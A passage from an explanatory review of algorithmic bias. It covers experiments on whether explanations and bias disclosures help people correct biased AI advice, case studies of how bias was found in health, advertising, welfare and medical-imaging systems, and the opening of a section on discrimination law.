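### Telling people about the bias

In the second round, participants knew that the AI favoured men. The table shows how much their selection-rate ratios changed from the first round:

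| What the researchers disclosed | No explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI used sex: the bias | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
| AI used college: the bias | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| AI used college: the bias and which colleges were women's | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.16 |

The disclosures worked best on indirect bias, where people had the most to learn. Participants who saw explanations and learned which colleges were women's colleges lowered their rating of the AI's fairness by 0.66 points and approved 10 percentage points more women. Among participants who saw no explanations, the same information lowered the rating by 0.42 points but did not significantly change the selection-rate ratio. These participants knew that the AI was unfair to women from certain colleges, but not how much the college had counted in each prediction.

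The people who saw explanations had started from a lower ratio, so this result alone is not a good argument for combining explanations with disclosures. Goyal and colleagues therefore also compared people who had both with people who had neither. The ratios differed by 0.03 or less, and none of the differences was significant. The disclosures had mostly reversed the drop in the ratio caused by the explanations. The researchers did not find the combination effective for making lending decisions fairer, though they recommend it for helping people recognise indirect bias.

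Two features of the design make these results less certain. Everyone received a disclosure between the rounds, so some of the change could have come from practice. In calculating the ratio, the researchers also counted neutral answers as agreement with the AI, even though many participants who acknowledged the bias against women's colleges answered neutrally after the full disclosure.

Others knew about the bias and followed the AI anyway. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another agreed that a woman would repay late because her chart had more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outnumbered the negatives if her sex had been left out. One participant, who had been told about the bias but not about the colleges, thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but could not tell from the charts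 whether it had occurred.

Participants who trusted AI more in general were less likely to notice the indirect bias. Participants' sex did not significantly affect their decisions or how fair they thought the AI was.

### The same advice with different words highlighted

Goyal's participants saw either the input that caused the bias or nothing. Many real explanations are more reassuring because they show only inputs that seem relevant. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) compared this kind of explanation with the kind that shows the input causing the bias, in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

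In one experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI. Recruiters who search for candidates online face a similar task. One group saw only the recommendations. For a second group, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced a model trained on job-related vocabulary, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For a third group, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced a model trained on vocabulary that predicts a person's sex. These included "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering".

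The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups received identical advice. The models were wrong on six of them, labelling three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, Gallaga reports that people shown highlighted gendered words rejected the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points more often than people shown highlighted job-related words. But they rejected more of both the correct and the wrong advice. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words highlighted and 56.9% with job-related words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 57.1% of the time.

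Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. The gap fell to 9.7 points when explanations highlighted gendered words, but widened when they highlighted job-related words.

Highlighting gendered words made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates, but it did so by moving errors from women to men. Participants became more likely to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one, and they mistook more male professors for teachers. Equal error rates don't show that judgement improved, because someone who tossed a coin for each biography would, on average, have equal error rates for women and men while being wrong half the time.

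The choice of biographies also made overruling the AI indiscriminately look harmless. When the AI called a woman a teacher or a man a professor, it was wrong exactly half the time, so rejecting that advice at random did not change accuracy on average. If the AI had been right in 90% of such cases, nine out of ten random rejections would have introduced a mistake. A recruiter who reacted to the word "wife" in the same way could make many more errors than these participants did.

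### Perceived fairness and actual fairness

Schoeffer and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's procedures were unbiased and ethical, and whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating was 3.53 among people who saw job-related words highlighted and 2.54 among those who saw gendered words. Both groups received identical advice, so the explanations alone accounted for the difference of about one point. An audit of the outputs for these 14 biographies would have found the same errors in both models.

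The reassuring explanation was accurate. The researchers used logistic regressions so that the highlighting would be faithful, and the first model did rely only on job-related words, but its recommendations were still biased. Deck and colleagues wanted people to regard a system as fair if and only if it is, and here an accurate explanation led people away from that goal.

People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating rejected 52% of its advice, while those who gave it the highest rejected 31%. But the balance between useful and harmful rejections was about the same at every rating. A company that measured perceived fairness could therefore estimate how often staff would overrule its AI, but not whether they would overrule it in the right cases.

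In the lending experiment, perceptions and decisions diverged even more. Participants who saw that the AI counted sex rated it as less fair, but then approved fewer women than participants who had seen no explanation. A bank that surveyed its staff could therefore find that they recognised the bias and wrongly conclude that they were correcting it.

People also disagree with formal measures about what fairness is. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary systems for predicting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate and one trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both:

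| | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Different | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they knew nothing about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to keep the difference. Yet in this example, the third system is worse than the first for Race B and no better for Race A. Tong and colleagues explain the result by people's beliefs about what causes the gap, which can seem legitimate if the disease is harder to detect in one group.

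The participants came mainly from technical mailing lists, student residences and data science groups, and they saw figures for imaginary systems instead of making decisions, so their preferences may not be typical. But the study suggests that showing people the figures may not be enough, because two people can see the same 10-point gap and disagree about whether it needs correcting.

### Clinicians and a faulty diagnostic model

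The participants in the lending and biography studies were not professionals, and one of Goyal's participants said they deferred to the AI because they were an amateur. Experts might recognise a bad reason in their own field. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

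The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see image-based explanations alongside the predictions.

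In this study, "biased" means the researchers had planted a clinical error in the model, which is not always social discrimination. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly pointed to irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An error tied to old age could harm one group more than another, but the study measured overall diagnostic accuracy, not differences between groups.

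Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of harm, and the explanations did not significantly reduce it. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have done nothing or prevented more than half of the harm. Unlike in the lending study, there is no sign that they made matters worse.

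The result is still discouraging, because the conditions were favourable. The readers were trained, and the explanation showed them a reason that was visibly irrelevant to the diagnosis. A loan officer who sees that an applicant's college counted against her has less reason to be suspicious, because a college might plausibly help predict her future income.

Explanations may add little for experts even when nobody has planted an error. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps did not improve it significantly further (88.5%). The study did not examine bias, and neither medical study shows how experienced recruiters or credit officers would respond to discrimination.

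### Charts of bias in parole decisions

The explanations discussed so far described which inputs influenced a prediction. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead gave people a chart showing how large the AI's racial bias was, which group it harmed, and how much each input contributed to it.

The researchers propose calculating such a chart in two steps. First, they measure a gap between groups. If 70% of the white prisoners whom the AI would refuse parole go on to reoffend, but only 50% of the Black prisoners it would refuse do, the gap is 20 points. Second, they shuffle one input, such as the number of previous crimes, among all the prisoners and measure the gap again. If it falls to 12 points, previous crimes contributed 8 points. The first step is an output audit and requires data on race and reoffending.

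The 48 participants were Americans without professional experience, 12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They granted or refused parole to candidates whose profiles were based on real criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The researchers copied each record across races and sexes, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending, and added photographs of faces.

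Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus a bias chart. Both the advice and the charts were simulated. The advice was right exactly half the time. The charts were generated from random numbers, and half showed high bias while the other half showed low bias.

Daish and colleagues report that on seven of ten measures, people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than when they decided alone. For example, the average gap between the shares of Black and white candidates refused parole fell from 27.1 percentage points to 14.4. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

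The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. People agreed 58.9% of the time when given advice alone and 56.6% of the time when also shown the charts (p = 0.305). The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

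The researchers say it is unclear why the charts made people fairer. The charts contained no real information about the advice, so they could not have helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The order of the conditions varied, which makes it less likely that people simply became more aware of bias as the study went on. One suggestion is that people recognise bias more readily in an AI than in themselves, and then try to counteract it. But the charts concerned only race, and the gap between men and women fell by about as much as the racial gap.

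### Why the parole result may be due to chance

A simpler explanation is the number of decisions participants made, which was 8 alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. The researchers calculated the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so that a bias against white candidates would not cancel out one against Black candidates. Measured this way, a gap can never be negative, and even someone with no bias will usually have one by chance. This gap tends to be larger when someone makes fewer decisions.

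Take someone who tosses a coin for every candidate. With four candidates of each race, she might easily refuse three Black candidates and one white one, a gap of 50 points. With 16 of each race, a gap that large would be very rare. Her average gap can be calculated exactly and compared with the study's results:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of each race | 4 | 8 | 16 |
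| Racial gap in refusals, participants | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Racial gap in refusals, coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

The figures are almost identical. The racial gap in how often people granted parole to candidates who would reoffend was also close to what coin tosses would give (34.4, 26.0 and 19.8 points in the study, compared with 37.5, 27.3 and 19.6 from coin tosses). Chance would also explain why the gap between the sexes fell when the charts showed only race.

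Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem and report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but the coin-toss figures suggest otherwise. A fall of this size would happen even if nobody's behaviour had changed, though this doesn't prove that the participants were unbiased or that the charts had no effect. Comparing the same number of decisions in each condition would be a fairer test.

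The study's other positive result has a similar weakness. On average, the share of a person's refusals that were correct, meaning that the candidate later reoffended, rose from 45.3% when people worked alone to 62.8% when they had the charts. But half of the candidates reoffended, and people working alone were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. The 45.3% average is presumably lower because it counts a person who refused one candidate as much as a person who refused five. This distortion would also shrink if each person made more decisions.

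### What a reviewer would need to know

The lending experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving people information about group outcomes, because everyone judged ten applicants in each round. Telling people the AI's selection-rate ratio significantly changed their own ratio only when they also saw explanations, and even then their ratio was only about what it would have been with neither.

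A statistic comparing groups can show that something is wrong, but not which decisions to change. If a loan officer learns that her bank's AI approves women two-thirds as often as men, she still can't tell whether a particular woman it refused would have been approved as a man. An explanation shows that sex or college counted against the applicant, but as in Barach's test, an input's share of the influence doesn't show whether it changed the outcome. Goyal and colleagues add that people who see applicants one at a time may struggle to judge which women most deserve a different decision.

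A bank that knows the ratio has already found the bias through an output audit. If it controls the model, it can correct the model instead of relying on hundreds of employees to compensate. Goyal and colleagues accept this, but point out that some organisations can only send cases to another company's model and receive answers. Such an organisation could still rerun each refused application with a different sex or college and tell the reviewer whether the answer changed. None of these experiments gave people that information. Barach's auditing tool produces similar information, but he tested it on census records and did not test whether its results helped reviewers make better decisions.

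## How bias was found in systems in real use

In most of those experiments, the researchers knew about the bias because they had planted it. When a hospital or a city is already using a system, someone has to discover the bias, often without much help from the system's owner. In the best-documented cases, investigators found it by comparing scores, errors or audiences across groups. Interpretability methods were more useful in medical imaging, where they showed that models relied on irrelevant details, though this is not the same as finding discrimination.

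### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. At the hospital where they worked, patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling others in the top 45%.

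The hospital gave the researchers scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

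To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients received less care, so their care cost $1,801 a year less on average. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated their needs.

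An auditor who compared the scores with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An output audit can miss serious bias if it tests a model against the same flawed outcome its developers chose.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not use an interpretability method for any of this, and one probably would not have helped. Suppose SHAP had attributed a patient's low score to the small number of medical bills in her file. That explanation could have been faithful to the model, and it would have seemed sensible, since healthy people have few bills. But it would not have shown that equally ill Black patients tend to have smaller bills.

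The researchers did need inside information, though. They point out that outsiders can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause unless they know what an algorithm predicts and from which data. Here the crucial fact was that the algorithm's target was costs, and a company could disclose that in one line of documentation.

They tested that diagnosis by training three new models on the same kinds of input, again without race. The models differed only in what they predicted:

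| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The hospital's doctors could have corrected some of the bias when they decided whom to enrol, but they corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. These results come from doctors' real decisions about their own patients, and they support the experiments in which human reviewers failed to correct a biased AI.

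The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Facebook's job adverts

The campaign group Global Witness had much less access. It placed four Facebook adverts for real vacancies and specified only that adults in the UK should see them, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. Facebook's delivery algorithm chose the audience. Global Witness reported that men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advert and 75% for the pilot advert, while women made up 95% for the nursery nurse advert and 77% for the psychologist advert.

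Anyone who can buy an advert could run this test. It produced strong evidence of a disparity but could not show the cause. According to IZA World of Labor's *Facebook gets accused of failing to prevent sexist job advertising*, Facebook replied that its system shows people the jobs that would interest them most. Facebook could also argue that its algorithm was finding qualified people, since far more men than women train as mechanics.

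Researchers at the University of Southern California designed a comparison that made this defence harder to sustain. DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* (2021) describes how they compared adverts for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and Instacart, where most are women. Facebook skewed the Domino's audience towards men and the Instacart audience towards women. Both jobs involve delivering orders to customers, so a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the skew. The researchers concluded that it went "beyond what can be legally justified" on the basis of qualifications.

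Human rights groups based four complaints in Europe on Global Witness's figures, as Duffy and Dotto (2023) reported for CNN, and rulings on Facebook's adverts followed. Explanations of individual decisions would have been of little use. A man who saw a job advert for mechanics might have learned that Facebook had classed him as interested in cars, which would seem harmless, and a woman who never saw the advert wouldn't have known there was a decision to ask about.

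### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year, and some investigations included home visits. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

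*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists at the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model. They spent nearly two years obtaining the material. Rotterdam gave them the source code, a list of inputs ranked by importance, its own evaluations and eventually the model itself. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it sent charts of the data in a web file whose code turned out to contain the actual records, without names.

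The journalists first compared how often different groups scored in the top 10%, which they treated as being flagged. They then made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Running both copies through the model amounted to a paired test on thousands of people.

| Change made to everyone's record | How much more often the model flagged them |
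|---|---|
| From strong Dutch to poor Dutch | About 2.2 times as often |
| From man to woman | About 1.25 times as often |
| From single Dutch man to migrant mother | More than 5 times as often |

The paired tests showed more bias against women than the group comparisons did. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the recorded sex from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Other differences between men and women offset about half of the effect. In artificial data that the journalists generated to check their results, the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though being a woman still raised a person's score. Someone who compared only the flagging rates would have missed the direct bias against women.

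Parents, by contrast, were disadvantaged mostly through inputs other than their number of children, such as their history of relationships. They appeared in the flagged group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict, but setting everybody's number of children to one produced a factor of only 1.09.

The city's ranking of inputs helped only a little. It showed that age was the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next, but not whether the model favoured the old or the young. The journalists changed people's ages and found that younger people scored higher, with the average score ranging from 0.45 to 0.559. The ranking also could not show that the model had little basis for scoring younger people higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

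Reading the list of inputs was more useful. About 20 of them concerned language, and the Netherlands Court of Audit had named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to discrimination. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the model's biases before its launch by examining its categories in light of Dutch welfare history. This is plausible for sex and language. But a list doesn't show how much each input matters. For example, being single was also an input, but it hardly affected the score.

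Auditors raised the alarm before the journalists did. A WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. Van Schie and colleagues say the system ended in 2023 and credit the journalists, but Braun and colleagues themselves say it ended in mid-2021.

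Rotterdam told the journalists that its own assessments had also found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. The journalists' main achievement was therefore to measure the bias and publish the results.

Rotterdam withheld the records of who had committed fraud, which made it impossible to compare error rates or rule out that some groups broke the rules more often. Those records would have been imperfect evidence anyway, because the city had sometimes chosen to investigate particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

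### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of other Dutch cities when it developed Smart Check, a system for deciding which new welfare applications deserved an investigation. The city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so people can see how each input changes the score. Rudin recommends this sort of model for high-stakes decisions. The city wrote in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that Smart Check made clear which data had led to an application being labelled worth investigating.

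The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to exclude proxies such as postcodes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the project went.

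City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
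|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen to judge fairness by the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse than Dutch applicants on that measure, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. But Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure in the table, so a city that had chosen that measure would have seen a bias against them instead.

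The bias was indirect because nationality was not an input to the model. The model's curves for assets and addresses did not show how these inputs affected people of different nationalities. City staff discovered the gap by counting errors for each group.

They then reweighted the training data. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. When they tested the new model on the same 2021 and 2022 applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

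In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time it investigated the applicants the model flagged. Now the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. It estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

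It is unclear why the bias reversed. The city appears to have used the same formula in its last test and in the pilot, so inspecting the formula would have given the same result both times. The applicants had changed, and so had the circumstances in which investigators judged them. The choice of threshold explains only why there were too many investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model predicted far too many problems.

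Chance may also have contributed to the gap, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the pilot. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, a gap this large between the sexes would appear by chance about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 25%, that would happen about one time in fifty.

The journalists also found a bias that the city had not looked for. Full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting the data by nationality had made this worse. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the counts for each group. The journalists had to trust those counts, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports nonetheless suggests that such arrangements could become a template for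 auditing public algorithms. They would let outsiders find bias without handling sensitive data.

The model's readability did have benefits. The journalists could enter an imaginary applicant and see how the model would evaluate them. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected to some of the inputs, and the city removed several, including age. This supports Rudin's claim that readable models are easier to debate. The council still opposed the whole project. It objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that did not depend on how the model worked.

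Bias remained after the pilot ended because the work went back to the city's caseworkers. The city's tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A caseworker's reasoning can't be read as a formula, but counting errors by group works for people as well as for models.

### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels

Explanations have helped more in finding irrelevant cues in medical images. In 2020, several teams reported that AI could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own models in the same way to see what such systems learned. They did not study products that hospitals were using.

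Like the earlier teams, they took images of patients with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any difference in style between the two sets to predict the diagnosis.

The researchers first saw a problem when they tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals and predictive performance fell by half. They then used saliency maps to look for the reason. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the image's edges, and the letters that mark its left or right side.

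To check this, the researchers trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and the reverse, and it often added or removed the same markers. They also swapped the markers between positive and negative images by hand. This changed the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is good evidence that the models used the markers. Heatmaps alone would not have been enough to show this, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that they also highlight tags a model ignores.

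DeGrave and colleagues conclude that tests at other hospitals cannot replace explanations. Some irrelevant cues, such as how patients are positioned, appear at many hospitals, so a model can pass an external test for the wrong reasons. They also showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's sex across hospitals. If more men than women in the data had COVID-19, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on both internal and external tests. This is a fair criticism of tests that measure only overall accuracy, though someone who thought to compare errors for men and women might find the shortcut.

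Researchers can find such cues without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each recognise only one irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in one popular collection of COVID-19 images, and none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. It can check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but only for properties that someone has built a detector for.

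### Skin-cancer apps and generated images

The most convincing success for interpretability comes from dermatology. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps that consumers could already download. Another was an academic model, and European regulators approved a later version of it.

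Saliency maps are poorly suited to this task. A map can show that a mole affected a classifier's output, but not whether the mole's colour, texture or outline mattered, because all three occupy the same place in the image. The researchers used counterfactual images instead. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to produce two slightly altered versions of a photo, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant.

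Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these pairs and recorded how the images differed. They saw the pairs in random order and didn't know which version the classifier considered malignant. If those versions usually had darker moles, for instance, the researchers inferred that the classifier treated dark pigment as a sign of cancer.

Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier, which matches how dermatologists judge moles. But the experts also noticed differences that should not matter. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the University of Washington's Allen School, one or more classifiers responded to hair or to pinkness in the surrounding skin. One responded to darker images and cooler colours, which may reflect only the lighting.

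Nobody had to list these cues in advance, so the method avoided the main weakness of most tests for bias. An ordinary output audit could have compared photos with more and less pink skin, but few auditors would have thought of it. The method required a great deal of expert labour. Counting how often a feature changed is also only a rough guide to how much it influenced the classifier, because some features may have been easier for the generative models to change than others.

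The counterfactual images gave a specific and valuable reason to suspect bias, but the study did not establish that the apps discriminated against anyone. A classifier that responds to the colour of surrounding skin might well make different errors for people with light and dark skin, but confirming this would require comparing those errors. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on an outside dataset that included diverse skin tones. The researchers mention this diversity as a possible reason, along with rare diseases and other differences from the training images.

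### Models that recognise race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from outside it. Their models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, where guessing would score 0.5, and usually did almost as well on images from other hospitals.

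The researchers then tried to find out how. Predictions based on body size, disease or breast density were much worse, with AUCs of 0.61 or lower. A combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65. Saliency maps did not identify any region that consistently mattered. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the models still had AUCs of at least 0.67. In most cases, the models performed nearly as well with only one ninth of an image.

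The models recognised race even in images that Gichoya and colleagues had filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers could not isolate the features responsible. The signal seemed to be spread throughout the image, like the blurred background that attribution methods failed to reveal in Adebayo's experiments.

This matters for attempts to find and remove information about race inside a model. Karvonen and Marks had some success removing a racial direction from language models' activations. But Gichoya and colleagues doubt that a similar approach would work in medical imaging. They recommend checking performance by race, sex and age, and recording patients' race in medical datasets to make these checks possible.

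Their study trained models to predict race and did not find any new racial disparity in diagnoses. A model trained to find pneumonia may not use the same information. They still write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different groups. The evidence for disparities comes from earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who compared errors across groups and found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often. Neither study showed that recognising race caused these errors.

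The mystery may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models were much worse at predicting race from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their limited success seemed to come from known characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

### The cases compared

| System | What investigators could use | First sign of a problem | What interpretability added |
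|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score (Obermeyer and colleagues) | Scores, health records, costs and the prediction target | Black patients were sicker at the same score | Nothing |
| Facebook job adverts (Global Witness) | An advertiser's account | Audiences of mostly one sex | Nothing |
| Rotterdam welfare score (Braun and colleagues) | Model, code and training data | Auditors' concerns about the inputs | A ranking that showed the importance of age |
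| Amsterdam's Smart Check (Lighthouse Reports) | Model, code and error counts by group | More wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants | A formula that people could read and debate |
| COVID-19 detectors (DeGrave and colleagues) | The researchers' own replicas | Worse results at other hospitals | The location of irrelevant cues |
| Skin-cancer classifiers (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues) | The models, including two consumer apps | Weak performance, then cues seen in generated images | Irrelevant cues that nobody had listed |
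| Race recognition in scans (Gichoya and colleagues) | The researchers' own models | Accurate predictions of race | No explanation of how the models did it |

An explanation of the model's output was not the first sign of bias in any of the four systems that made decisions about patients, jobseekers or welfare recipients. The consumer skin apps come closest to an exception, because generated images revealed cues that the apps' accuracy scores had not.

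These published cases are not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) says it made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to grant such full access. Even there, officials released some of the most useful data by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). Developers of other skin-cancer classifiers refused to share their models with DeGrave, Cai and colleagues.

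This selection of cases probably favours output audits, since outsiders can often study only a system's outputs. A bank whose developers use SHAP to find a suspicious input, and remove it before launch, has little reason to tell anyone. But researchers who develop interpretability methods are more likely to publish cases where their methods worked. The cases also can't show how common bias is, because journalists and researchers seldom write about systems in which they found no bias.

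## How regulators and courts have established discrimination

Gaps between groups, like those in Rotterdam's welfare scores or Facebook's job adverts, aren't automatically unlawful. A company can defend unequal results if it has a good enough reason for the practice that produced them. Regulators and courts have mostly relied on group statistics to show a gap, and explanations have mattered later in a case, if at all.

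### The stages of an indirect discrimination case

EU and US law handle indirect discrimination in much the same order. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the EU's equality directives use similar definitions. Under these definitions, a rule that looks neutral is discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

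Under Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. EU law raises a similar question by requiring that a practice that causes a disparity be "necessary".

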